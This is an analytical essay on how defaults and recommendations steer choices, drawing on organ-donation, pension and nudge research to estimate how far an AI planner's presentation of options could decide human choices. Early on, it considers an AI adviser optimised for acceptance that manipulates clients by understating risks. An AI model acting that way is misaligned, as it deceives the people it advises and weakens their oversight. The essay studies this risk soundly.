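# Defaults and choice architecture as evidence on how AI recommendations steer human choices

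## Defaults, rankings and recommendations: terms, mechanisms and measurement

An AI planner is an AI system that proposes one or more courses of action and leaves a person to accept, change or reject them. Examples include a coding assistant that describes how it would fix a bug and waits for approval, a chatbot that suggests three laptops, and an advice tool that puts forward two pension funds. When a planner presents options, one comes first, one may be labelled "recommended", and one may go ahead if nobody objects. Psychologists and economists have studied such details for decades, mostly without AI, under the name of choice architecture, which covers which option is preselected, the order and number of options, and the figures beside them. Changing these details can affect people's choices a lot or hardly at all. A large part of the evidence on what to expect when an AI system arranges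 the options comes from donor registers, pension schemes and hotel websites.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, builds a general proposal on this arrangement. Drexler expects machines to make fast tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, because humans are too slow to compete. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer an excellent set of options, each with its projected costs, benefits and risks. Senior people can therefore keep their authority and give up little by doing so. Drexler argues that even in a hurry, a decision maker could scan the menu and make "a quick, gut choice".

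Drexler also considered the worry that such a capable adviser would manipulate its clients. If developers optimise an adviser for the results of its advice, it can score better by finding better plans or by making clients more likely to accept its plans, for instance by understating the risks. If developers instead optimise it for the results a plan would bring assuming the client accepts it, the chance of acceptance doesn't affect its score, so manipulation isn't rewarded. Drexler grants that competition between developers may still favour seductive advisers.

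Even where that solution works, it removes only a motive, and a menu arranged without one still has to list some option first. The options on Drexler's menu are also hard to rank on their merits, because the plans are meant to differ in their mix of cost, benefit and risk so that the client's priorities decide. People have the least basis for deciding in choices like these, so a label or a place in the list could plausibly tip them. Human selection is a real check on the AI if presentation settles one choice in twenty, but if it settles most of them, whoever or whatever arranges the menu is making the strategic decisions, and the quick gut choice begins to look like the scheme's main weakness. Much of the proposal's value as a safeguard therefore depends on how often presentation settles the choice, which experiments can estimate.

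### Terms

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. For example, a new phone rings with the maker's ringtone until the owner changes it. Someone who keeps the default without weighing the alternatives has made a passive choice. A form that requires the applicant to tick yes or no forces an active choice. A recommendation is an option that someone marks or argues for as the best, and it need not be the default. When a waiter recommends the fish, the diner still has to order it.

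A ranking is the order in which options are listed, such as a search engine's list of plumbers. The position effect is the change in an option's chance of being noticed or chosen that results from its place in the ranking. The menu is the set of options. Its length matters as well as its contents, since choosing from six ice-cream flavours is different from choosing from forty. A menu may include a dominated option, which is worse than another option whatever happens, such as the more expensive of two identical phone contracts. An anchor is a number seen beforehand that pulls a later estimate or valuation towards it. Shops use this effect when they leave the old price legible on a sale ticket.

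A nudge is a change in choice architecture meant to shift choices without removing options or changing prices much. The term covers defaults, but also reminder letters, calorie labels and messages about what the neighbours do, and this variety is a problem when researchers average results across all nudges.

One message from an AI planner can contain nearly everything on this list. The planner might offer three plans (a menu), put the one it rates highest first (a ranking), argue for that plan in a paragraph (a recommendation), estimate the cost (a possible anchor) and say that work will start in a minute unless the user objects (a default).

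### Why people keep the default

Defaults have attracted the most theory because they look minor but can accompany large differences in what people choose. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites donor registration rates in the high nineties per cent in countries where people must opt out and in the tens where they must opt in. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms for the effect of defaults.

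One explanation for default effects is effort. Leaving the default may mean filling in and mailing a form, and it also means working out what one wants, which can be harder. If effort were the only reason people kept defaults, defaults should matter mostly when little is at stake, unless people fail to make an effort when it would be worthwhile. In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) thought the large effects of defaults on retirement saving were hard to reconcile with the idea that people spend their effort optimally.

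Another mechanism is implied endorsement: people take the default as a hint about what the person who set it thinks they should do. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and concluded that default effects arise partly because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, confirmed that people who are more willing to be donors are also more likely to think that enrolment should be the default, so the inference has some basis. Participants who saw only the default inferred the policymaker's preferences from it. The replication also added a condition with no default. People still made guesses about the policymaker's views, and a default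 of not enrolling seemed closer to having no default than a default of enrolling did. It seems that people are more likely to read a default as advice when it preselects an action than when it preselects inaction.

The remaining mechanism is the reference point. A person may treat the default as something they already have, so the losses from switching to any alternative weigh more than the gains. To study the thinking behind this, Dinner and colleagues drew on Query Theory, which holds that people weigh a choice by asking themselves for reasons one question at a time, and that the first question brings up more reasons than the next because earlier answers interfere with later ones. A default changes which question people ask first.

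In their test, participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home and installed either cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs or expensive, efficient fluorescent ones. The contractor offered to switch to the other type for free. Before choosing, participants wrote down every thought they had about the decision, and then marked each one as for or against one of the bulbs. Among the 190 people in the analysis, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were.

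Participants also listed more arguments for the installed bulb, and listed them earlier. The researchers scored each list by subtracting the number of thoughts favouring the alternative from the number favouring the default, then dividing by the total. Participants whose lists leaned towards fluorescent bulbs chose incandescent ones 6.2% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the others. Once the researchers controlled for the content of the lists, the default had no significant further effect on choices. By contrast, people who agreed that they had chosen a bulb because the contractor seemed to want it, or because it was easier, were no more likely to keep the default.

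Endorsement and effort may still matter. The experiment measured them by asking people why they had chosen as they did, and people are poor at explaining their own choices. Everyone also had to write out their thoughts before choosing, so they were unlikely to accept the default just to save effort. The lists of thoughts might also reflect people's preferences rather than cause them, since someone who already leans towards a bulb will think of its advantages first. To address this last problem, Dinner and colleagues set the order of the questions in a further experiment and found that doing so could reduce the default effect.

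Of the ways defaults influence choice, endorsement carries over most directly to an AI's recommendation, since a recommendation is an open endorsement. Its effect should also depend on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Effort carries over in part. Accepting a recommended plan saves the work of comparing three, whether or not the plan would go ahead by itself. The physical effort of switching matters only when accepting takes a click and changing takes a paragraph of typing, and then the recommendation is close to being a default as well. The reference point may not carry over, because a "recommended" label doesn't give anyone possession of anything. Still, people may soon come to see a finished itinerary with dates and prices as *the* plan. Query Theory says a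 default leads people to think first of reasons for choosing it, and a recommendation that opens with the reasons for one option supplies them directly. That parallel is conjecture, but an experiment could test it.

### Measuring how far a recommendation steers

In a hypothetical experiment, a large group of people choose between two plans, A and B. The experimenter randomly splits the group in half, recommends A to one half and B to the other, and counts how many people in each half choose each plan. A share *r* of the people follow whatever recommendation they see, and the rest ignore it and choose A with probability *q*.

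- With A recommended, A gets *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*.
- With B recommended, A gets (1 − *r*)*q*.

The term (1 − *r*)*q* appears in both lines, so subtracting leaves *r*. This difference, the steering effect, is the change in the share choosing an option when the default, top place or recommendation moves to it from its rival. Calculating it doesn't require knowing *q*, which includes everything about how good and how popular A is.

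In the light-bulb experiment the steering effect is 43.8 − 20.2 = 23.6 percentage points. On this simple model, about 24% of the participants kept whatever the contractor had installed. Of the other 76%, roughly a quarter wanted incandescent bulbs (20.2 divided by 76.4 is 26%). Applying that 26% to the whole group requires a further assumption, as Goldin and Reck (2018) explain in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. The data can reveal the preferences of people who choose the same option however the choice is presented. Extending those preferences to everyone requires knowing how preferences relate to sensitivity to the presentation. The two may well be related, since *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option in question.

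Moving the recommendation from A to its rival B measures its influence better than switching it on and off. Suppose the followers, left alone, would choose like everybody else. A then gets *q* with no recommendation, and recommending it adds only *r*(1 − *q*). If 90% would choose A anyway and 30% follow any recommendation, switching it on adds three percentage points. The same 30% would choose B if it were recommended, so an observer who saw only the three-point change could easily conclude, wrongly, that recommendations hardly matter.

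Some people, a share *c*, choose the opposite of whatever the AI recommends. A's share is then *r* + (1 − *r* − *c*)*q* when the AI recommends A, and *c* + (1 − *r* − *c*)*q* when it recommends B. The steering effect is the difference, *r* − *c*, so it is a lower bound on *r*, the share who follow the recommendation. If 30% follow it and 10% do the opposite, the steering effect is 20 points, although the recommendation determined the choice for 40% of people. A steering effect of zero could mean that the two groups are the same size, though an exact balance is unlikely.

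When people choose an amount rather than an option, the matching measure is pass-through, the fraction of the difference between two recommendations that shows up in final choices. If an AI advises some people to save 4% of their pay and others 8%, and the two groups end up one percentage point apart on average, the pass-through is a quarter. This could mean that a quarter of the people followed the advice exactly or that everyone moved a quarter of the way toward it, and the averages alone cannot distinguish these cases.

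Companies and researchers often have a different number, the approval rate, which is the share of proposals that people accept. It cannot serve the same purpose because it covers only what happened under one recommendation, not what would happen under the other. All three groups below approve plan A nine times out of ten.

| Share who follow any recommendation (*r*) | Chance that the rest choose A (*q*) | A's share when the AI recommends A | A's share when the AI recommends B | Steering effect |
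|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

In the top row, the AI proposed what people already wanted and had no influence on their choices. In the bottom row, people would have accepted almost any answer it proposed. Approval counts for coding agents are consistent with either case. A low approval rate is also ambiguous, since it may result from independent users or from bad plans.

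A large steering effect doesn't prove that people are using bad judgement. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that default effects are at least partly rational, because the people who set defaults tend to set them in ways that carry information about the choice. Suppose an AI picks the better of two plans 90% of the time, a person unaided picks it 60% of the time, and half of all people follow the AI. The group then gets the better plan 75% of the time (half of 90 plus half of 60), and the followers do best. If the AI's accuracy falls to 40% and half still follow it, the group gets the better plan only 50% of the time. The steering effect is the same in both cases. It measures how much the outcome depends on the recommender, but whether that dependence helps people depends on how good the recommendations are. Showing that people follow recommendations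 *badly* takes a different experiment, one in which they choose the recommended option even though they could tell it was worse, as with a dominated option.

### How large the effects are on average

To pool experiments with different outcomes, researchers usually convert the results to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals within a group). If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average member of the treated group scores above 50% of the untreated group when *d* is 0, 58% when it is 0.2, and 75% when it is 0.68. Researchers can also convert yes-or-no choices, and the 23.6-point effect in the light-bulb experiment becomes a *d* of about 0.5.

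The figure of 0.68 is the average effect of defaults that Jachimowicz and colleagues found across 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version, so the two groups had opposite defaults and the result is a steering effect in the sense above. In the yes-or-no studies, the effect averaged 27 percentage points. Adjusting for several results coming from the same articles lowered the average *d* only to 0.63.

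The results vary widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two the default backfired. Chance explains about 2% of the variation. Almost two thirds of it lies between studies within the same article, so even one team's experiments differ widely. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and, less certainly, smaller effects on environmental ones. Neither the presence of a real financial consequence nor the setting, field or laboratory, explained the differences. The financial result is early, crude evidence about stakes, because the comparison used only two categories and grouped a few cents of a participant's fee with substantial sums.

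For AI recommendations, the most interesting result is that defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate each study from 0 to 2 on how strongly its design would suggest endorsement. Each extra point went with an increase of 0.32 in *d*, so the gap between the lowest and highest ratings was about 0.64, nearly the size of the whole average effect. Defaults that resembled the status quo also did better, by 0.31, although this finding weakened under a stricter analysis. Ease made no difference, but few of the experiments made leaving the default laborious. None came near Chile's former requirement of a notarised statement from anyone who did not want to be an organ donor. The coders were also judging from descriptions, and they agreed only moderately about endorsement and ease. The endorsement result compares studies that differ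 in many other ways, so it fits the idea that advice is a large part of how defaults work but does not prove it.

Averages like these come out too high if statistically insignificant results go unpublished, because a small study has to find a large effect to reach significance. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for the usual sign of this, small studies with suspiciously large effects, and did not find it. Trim and fill, a method that estimates the missing studies and adds them to the data, raised their average to 0.80. They warn that such tests are unreliable when effects vary this much.

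The evidence for nudges in general is much weaker. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects of every kind of nudge and reported an average *d* of 0.43, along with moderate publication bias. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data using a method that runs many models of how results go missing and gives most weight to those that best predict the data. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 with only the most precise result from each study. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and found averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

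Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their doubts about nudges. One of their three corrections, trim and fill, also gives some support to defaults, because it cut the general average from 0.43 to 0.08 but had raised the average for defaults. The results from Maier and colleagues are less favourable. They looked separately at nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, and their estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43. The data were inconclusive about whether the average effect in that category was zero, while the evidence for nudges that only supply information pointed firmly to zero. The category also includes nudges other than defaults, so this result doesn't establish the effect of defaults alone, but it is a reason to treat 0.68 as more of an upper estimate than a midpoint.

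There is also a dispute about whether the average effect is really near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correcting models assume a symmetrical bell curve of true effects. In the published data, 91% of the estimates are positive, most of them small, with a long tail of large ones. A bell curve can fit that shape only if its centre is near zero and many negative results are missing. That may be the case, but it is also possible that most nudges do little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire, in which case the average is above zero and few results are missing. The data fit both explanations. An analysis without the bell-curve assumption put the average of the positive effects at 0.37, with a wide margin of 0.14 to 0.60.

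The objection to a single average is sound, but the replacement figure is somewhat suspect because an average of only positive effects must be positive. Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects still average 0.44 under one of the correcting models. But that model has a spread of 0.5, and the positive half of any bell curve with that spread, centred on zero, averages 0.40. The 0.44 therefore mostly reflects how much the effects vary, and it is little help to someone about to try a new nudge who does not know whether its effect will be positive.

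A cleaner way to deal with missing results is to use a complete set of trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the full trial records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. In 126 trials on more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in 26 comparable academic trials. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each group and could reliably detect only effects above about six points, while the government trials had around 10,000 in each group. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten trials that had no significant result. Correcting for this lowered the academic average to 3.2 points. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the blog Data Colada, object that such averages combine results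 that can't meaningfully be compared and include some invalid tests, which is a fairly strong objection to the 8.7-point average.

It would be a mistake to discount laboratory findings about defaults by the fall from 8.7 to 1.4, because DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main comparison. The government teams had hardly tried any, for institutional reasons, and most of their nudges were letters and emails that used simplification, reminders or comparisons. DellaVigna and Linos expect defaults to have larger effects. An AI's recommendation falls somewhere between a letter and a default. Like a letter, it takes effect only if the person acts on it, but it arrives at the moment of choice and picks out one option, as a default does.

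More recent and larger syntheses have not settled the matter. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after it, but these figures cover financial incentives and "boosts", which train people to decide better, as well as nudges. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes another synthesis, of 14 meta-analyses of nudging with some 30 million participants, in which the corrected average was indistinguishable from zero. Most of those meta-analyses were of low or critically low quality, and the synthesis found no reliable way to identify the settings where nudges work. These averages are a poorer guide to the effect of an AI's recommendation than individual experiments that moved a default or a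 recommendation from one option to another and counted who went with it.

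## Organ donor registration: a default that changes the record more than the outcome

Every country that transplants organs needs a rule for people who die without recording whether they wanted to be donors. The state counts them as non-donors under an opt-in rule and as willing donors under an opt-out rule, also called presumed or deemed consent. Researchers can follow the effects of this default unusually far, from registration to transplant.

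In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared organ donation consent rates in 11 European countries. On average, about 98% of people counted as consenting in the seven opt-out countries, compared with about 15% in the four opt-in countries. The rate was 99.98% in Austria and 12% in neighboring Germany. The Netherlands had the highest opt-in rate, 27.5%, after a campaign sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of under 16 million. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, credit Johnson and Goldstein's paper with stimulating research on the subject.

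Countries differ in more than their donation laws, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state. The opt-in group read that residents were non-donors unless they changed their status, and the opt-out group read that residents were donors unless they changed it. Changing status took a mouse click. A third group had to choose with no default. In the opt-in group 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default. The steering effect between the two defaults is therefore 40 percentage points.

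Agreement in the group with no default was within three points of the opt-out group, so nearly all the difference came from the opt-in default. The opt-out default also seems to have misrepresented fewer people, since most of those who had to choose wanted to be donors. Implied endorsement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people in the replication described earlier interpreted a default of not enrolling much like having no default, yet here such a default lowered agreement by 37 points. Physical effort can't explain much either, since switching took one click. The reference point is therefore a likely cause, although a sample of 161 people is too small to be conclusive.

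The gap between the countries was about twice as large as the gap in the experiment. Johnson and Goldstein attributed this partly to the effort of changing one's status in real life, which can require forms, phone calls and letters. But the two figures also measure different things, because everyone in the experiment answered a question, whereas an opt-out country counts people who record no choice as consenting. According to the *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025) from NHS Blood and Transplant, the UK's organ donation agency, 41.6% of the UK population had opted in by March 2025 and 3.9% had opted out. The other 54.5%, including children, had recorded nothing. By the method of the 2003 comparison, the UK's consent rate is 96% under its present opt-out laws and would be 42% under opt-in, even with the same recorded choices.

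Even when people do agree, they may not act on it. Steffel and colleagues describe an experiment by Moseley and Stoker with 4,005 British adults. At the end, non-donors could visit the official registration site. Some had to tick a box to go there, while others had to untick one to avoid it. Preselecting the visit raised agreement by 53% in relative terms, but fewer than 1% of all participants then completed a registration.

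### From the register to the operation

Johnson and Goldstein themselves found a much smaller effect on donation than on registration. They compared the number of deceased donors in 17 European countries from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion. Opt-out countries had an estimated 16.4 donors per million people, 16% more than the 14.1 in opt-in countries. Recorded consent was more than six times as high in opt-out countries.

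NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025) shows where potential donors drop out. The audit covers deaths in UK intensive care units and emergency departments between April 2024 and March 2025, excluding patients over 80.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Audited deaths | 35,467 |
| Met the criteria for referral as a potential donor | 6,880 |
| Referred to the donation service | 6,486 |
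| Family approached about donation | 2,911 |
| Family agreed | 1,713 |
| Became a donor | 1,398 |

Many of these losses have nothing to do with anyone's wishes. Doctors rule out patients on medical grounds, and coroners sometimes refuse permission. Hospital staff also failed to refer 385 patients who met the criteria and whose treatment doctors were withdrawing. In 230 of those cases, nobody had considered donation. A register can't make up for a shortage of staff, intensive care beds or transplant surgeons.

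The second active decision comes when a nurse talks to the family. By then the patient may have chosen actively, by registering or telling relatives, or passively, by doing nothing, but the relatives have to give an answer either way. In 2024/25, families supported donation in 86.5% of cases where the patient had expressed a decision to opt in, but in only 48.2% of cases where consent was deemed because the patient had done nothing. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that in the following year families refused in 602 of 1,092 deemed-consent cases. They also overruled 167 people who had expressed a wish to donate.

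The difference between 86.5% and 48.2% doesn't measure the effect of registering, because people who register probably come from families that already favour donation and might have agreed anyway. But interviews support the idea that relatives give little weight to silence. In *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England*, Mc Laughlin, Williams and colleagues (2024) spoke to 103 relatives and friends of 83 potential donors. Most families still felt that the decision was theirs, although their legal role was to support a decision already made. They did not regard deemed consent as a genuine choice, because the dead person might never have made one.

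An opt-out default can leave families with less evidence of what the person wanted when they decide whether to support donation. Steffel and colleagues cite a study of EU countries by Ugur, who found that people under opt-out rules were less likely to register a wish to donate. Someone who would have signed up under opt-in may see no need to do so under opt-out, which leaves the family to guess. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) now says that expressed consent is preferable and deemed consent should be the exception, because a recorded decision helps to win the family's support.

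The family's role varies by country. In Austria, doctors can remove organs without consulting relatives unless the dead person had opted out, so the default can determine whether organs are removed, provided the hospital is equipped to do it. The UK has a "soft" opt-out law, which families can override in practice. A soft opt-out law changes less than it appears to, because when someone has recorded no decision, the family can often consent under opt-in and can still refuse under soft opt-out.

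### What happened when countries switched

The most direct test compares the same country before and after it changes the default. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, using yearly counts of deceased donors up to 2022. Their Bayesian regression gave each country its own starting level and trend, allowed for the pandemic, and estimated how much the odds of donation shifted when the law changed. The odds rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the policy. The switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds (95% interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise). The data were about 160 times as probable under a model with no policy effect as under a model with one. Dallacker and colleagues also looked for a gradual effect and found no change in the trend after the switch.

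The interval is probably too narrow. The model treats donors as independent draws from the population, so apart from the pandemic it makes little allowance for events that raise or lower a whole country's numbers in a particular year. The sample is also small. Of 39 opt-out countries, 34 were excluded because reliable records began too late, because doctors had presumed consent before it became law, or both. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a large and general benefit.

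Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, added a comparison group. They followed 24 countries from 2000 to 2023, during which six switched to opt-out and 18 kept opt-in. They compared the change in donor rates after each switch with the change over the same years in countries that hadn't switched. This removes influences that affect both groups equally, but it assumes that, after adjustment for national income and road deaths, donor rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the switches.

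Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people a year, with an interval from −0.70 to 3.12. From a starting rate of 16.7 per million, that is a rise of about 7%, with a range from a 4% fall to a 19% rise. Johnson and Goldstein's original estimate of 16% is inside that range, so this study does not rule out a modest benefit. The average also combines very different results. Argentina and Wales each gained about five donors per million, while England lost more than three. England switched in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and its result shows that other events can easily outweigh the effect of a change in the law.

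The number of living donors, who give a kidney or part of a liver, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29% (interval −8.63 to −0.55). The fall was large enough to cancel the gain in deceased donors, although the combined change was not statistically significant. Güntürkün and colleagues propose that people become less willing to donate while alive because they think opt-out has solved the shortage. In their experiments, opt-out rules did make people think the supply of organs was more adequate, and reduced their willingness to give to friends and strangers, but not to close family. This effect seems too small to explain the whole fall, because they put altruistic donations at only 10% of living kidney donations in the UK and 7% in the US. The three countries with individually significant falls (England, Scotland and the Netherlands) also switched to opt-out during the pandemic. But the pandemic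 can't be the full explanation either, because leaving out the years from 2020 onwards did not reverse the pattern.

These estimates depend heavily on which countries and years are included. An earlier version, *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2024), used data from 33 countries up to 2019. In that analysis, deceased donors rose by 2.79 per million, a statistically significant increase of 18%, and living donors fell by 3.56 per million. Both changes had the same direction in the later version, but the evidence for an increase in deceased donors was much weaker.

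### Why the evidence conflicts

Steffel and colleagues reviewed 14 studies comparing countries and concluded that the research favours opt-out, with donation rates roughly 30% higher on average. They call the advantage consistent, which slightly overstates the evidence. Two of the studies showed no difference in how often potential donors became actual donors, and a third showed a difference too uncertain to support a conclusion. They also recognise that consent law is one of many influences, and that investment in hospitals matters at least as much.

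Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Countries that chose opt-out differ from those that didn't in ways that also affect donation. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) covers 26 countries and reports that opt-out is associated with 9.6 more transplants from deceased donors per million people. But 10 of the 16 opt-out countries have Catholic majorities, compared with 2 of the 10 opt-in countries, and all five countries with English-style common law use opt-in. The Netherlands was the only country in the sample to change its default, and appears in both groups. Statistical adjustment can't reliably separate the effect of the law from the effects of other differences between the countries.

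Reformers often treat Spain as a model. It introduced opt-out in 1979, but Dallacker and colleagues point out that donation began to rise only ten years later, after the country had built a network of transplant coordinators. Researchers who compare countries can therefore mistake the coordinators' effect for the law's.

Steffel and colleagues also cite before-and-after studies. Most found increases, but few allowed for existing trends. At the 2.7% yearly growth that Dallacker and colleagues estimated, donation would rise by 30% in ten years with no change in the law. Kidney donations in Belgium roughly doubled within three years of its 1986 law. Growth at that rate can't explain the doubling, but without comparison countries it isn't clear how much of it the law caused.

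Family vetoes may account for some of the remaining disagreement. All six switching countries in Güntürkün and colleagues' later study began with soft laws, so their results are weak evidence about a strict system like Austria's. Dallacker and colleagues cite a scenario analysis by Molina-Pérez and colleagues, which estimated a gain of 0 to 5% from changing the default alone when doctors respect the family's wishes. For soft laws, the evidence seems to best support a small effect on the number of deceased donors. The 30% figure is probably too high, but neither study of recent switches can rule out a small benefit.

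### When an AI's plan meets a second decision

Like the donor register, a log of approvals for an AI planner's proposals can fill up with agreement that nobody actively gave. Whether this matters depends on what must happen before a proposal is carried out. If an AI system designs a house extension and the owner accepts the preselected version, a lender and a planning officer must still agree before building starts. But if the system books non-refundable flights, sends an email or deletes files as soon as the user approves, there is no later decision, so steering the approval also steers the outcome. Pension enrolment also works this way, because contributions can start leaving a worker's pay without anyone else's agreement.

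Adding a second approval step helps only if someone makes a decision at that step. If the plan goes ahead unless a manager objects within a day, the second step is another default. The manager also needs to know how the client gave the first approval. Bereaved families know that deemed consent may mean only that the person never objected, and they give it less weight. A manager who sees "approved by the client" may not know whether the client compared three plans or left a box ticked, and could treat a passive choice as an active one.

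The organ donation result only partly carries over to AI recommendations. A family decides whether to donate, the same choice the default addressed, so it can completely undo the default's effect. A reviewer of an AI's plan often sees only the plan that the first person accepted. If plans A and B would both pass review, and the default moved 40% of clients from B to A, the reviewer will approve A and the default's full effect will remain. A second decision protects people from plans that a reviewer would reject, but it does much less to protect their choice between acceptable plans.

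## Automatic pension enrolment: a default that weakens over time

A pension default takes effect without a second decision, unlike an entry on a donor register. Workers can change their contributions later, so researchers can track how long the default lasts. Most of the evidence comes from the American 401(k), a workplace account in which employees save part of their pay, usually before tax and often with a matching contribution from the employer. In an opt-in plan, new employees save nothing until they sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer deducts a set percentage of pay and puts it in a default fund unless the employee chooses otherwise.

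### The first fifteen months

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that introduced automatic enrolment on 1 April 1998. People who joined from that date saved 3% of their pay in a money market fund, a safe investment with low returns, unless they chose something else. Existing staff still had to sign up. Both groups could save up to 15% of their pay. After a year's service, the company added 50 cents for every dollar they saved, on savings of up to 6% of pay.

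In June 1999, 86% of the employees hired in the first year of automatic enrolment were saving in the plan, compared with about half of those hired the year before. The earlier group had been at the company longer, so Madrian and Shea also compared the groups at the same length of service, 3 to 15 months, and found that only 37% of the earlier group were saving. But that group had been eligible for the plan for only three months at that point, because the company had just abolished a one-year waiting period. The true effect on participation is therefore probably between 37 and 49 percentage points, the gaps found in the two comparisons.

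The clustering at the default is more striking. Of all the new employees, 65% saved exactly 3%, the default rate, compared with about 4% of the earlier group at the same length of service. About 61% had both the default rate and the default fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had chosen. Almost none of that 61% can be explained by employees who would have chosen the combination anyway, so the steering effect was about 60 percentage points.

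Some employees at the 3% default would have saved more without it. If automatic enrolment had only drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of new employees would have been at 3%. Another 12% were also at that rate, and they seem to have been people who would have signed up anyway at a different rate. The most popular rate before the change was 6%. Among savers, the average rate fell from 7.4% to 4.4%. Participation more than doubled, but average saving across all employees rose by only 1.1% of pay, according to the literature review in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023). By 26 months of service, the gain at the same company was 0.5%.

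The default was already weakening within those 15 months. The share of savers with both the default rate and the default fund fell from 92% just after joining to 57%, as savers gradually changed how much they saved or where they put it. Hardly anyone stopped saving, because the people who opted out altogether did so in their first month.

Another employer later raised its default saving rate from 3% to 6%, which allows the steering effect to be measured between two positive rates. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) report in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* that after 15 to 24 months, 24% of employees under the 3% default were saving 6%, compared with 49% under the 6% default. A steering effect of 25 percentage points therefore remained more than a year after the first decision.

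### From 2.6% of pay to 0.6%

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) asked in *Smaller than We Thought?* how much such policies add to retirement savings in the long run. Of the nine American firms they studied, four had introduced automatic enrolment, two had added automatic increases to their existing automatic enrolment, and three had introduced both together. Automatic increases raise an employee's saving rate by one percentage point a year unless the employee objects. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after these changes with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

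For each employee, they worked out how much money would remain in the retirement system after the person left the firm, assuming a steady 5% return. They converted that amount into the constant saving rate that would have produced it. They assumed that people who left would join a firm with the same kind of plan and behave the same way there. The difference between the two groups' average rates is the long-run gain from the policy.

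The table shows how the estimated gain, as a percentage of pay, shrinks as each row adds a further correction. The last column weights the nine firms equally.

| What the estimate takes into account | Enrolment only (4 firms) | Increases only (2 firms) | Both (3 firms) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year projected forward, with 85% accepting increases | 2.20 | 1.82 | 3.50 | 2.6 |
| Actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 | 2.2 |
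| Five years of actual saving | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 | 1.4 |
| Withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The 85% in the first row comes from an earlier study, which mostly counted people who had not opted out before their first increase was due. Choi and colleagues counted increases that took effect. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43% of employees had the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Some of the rest had already reached their plan's ceiling, and without them the figures are 54%, 48% and 39%. Acceptance was higher in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, at 60% or more on all three dates. Using Vanguard's rates would raise the estimated gain by about 0.4 points at the five firms with automatic increases.

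Even these acceptance figures overstate the policy's influence, for the same reason that approval rates do. At one firm, 30% of employees with automatic increases raised their saving by exactly one point on the first due date, compared with 3% of the earlier group on the equivalent date. But across the five firms, average saving rates then rose at similar speeds in both groups. Choi and colleagues infer that most people who accepted the increases would have saved more at about the same pace anyway, so the default affected when they decided more than how much they ended up saving.

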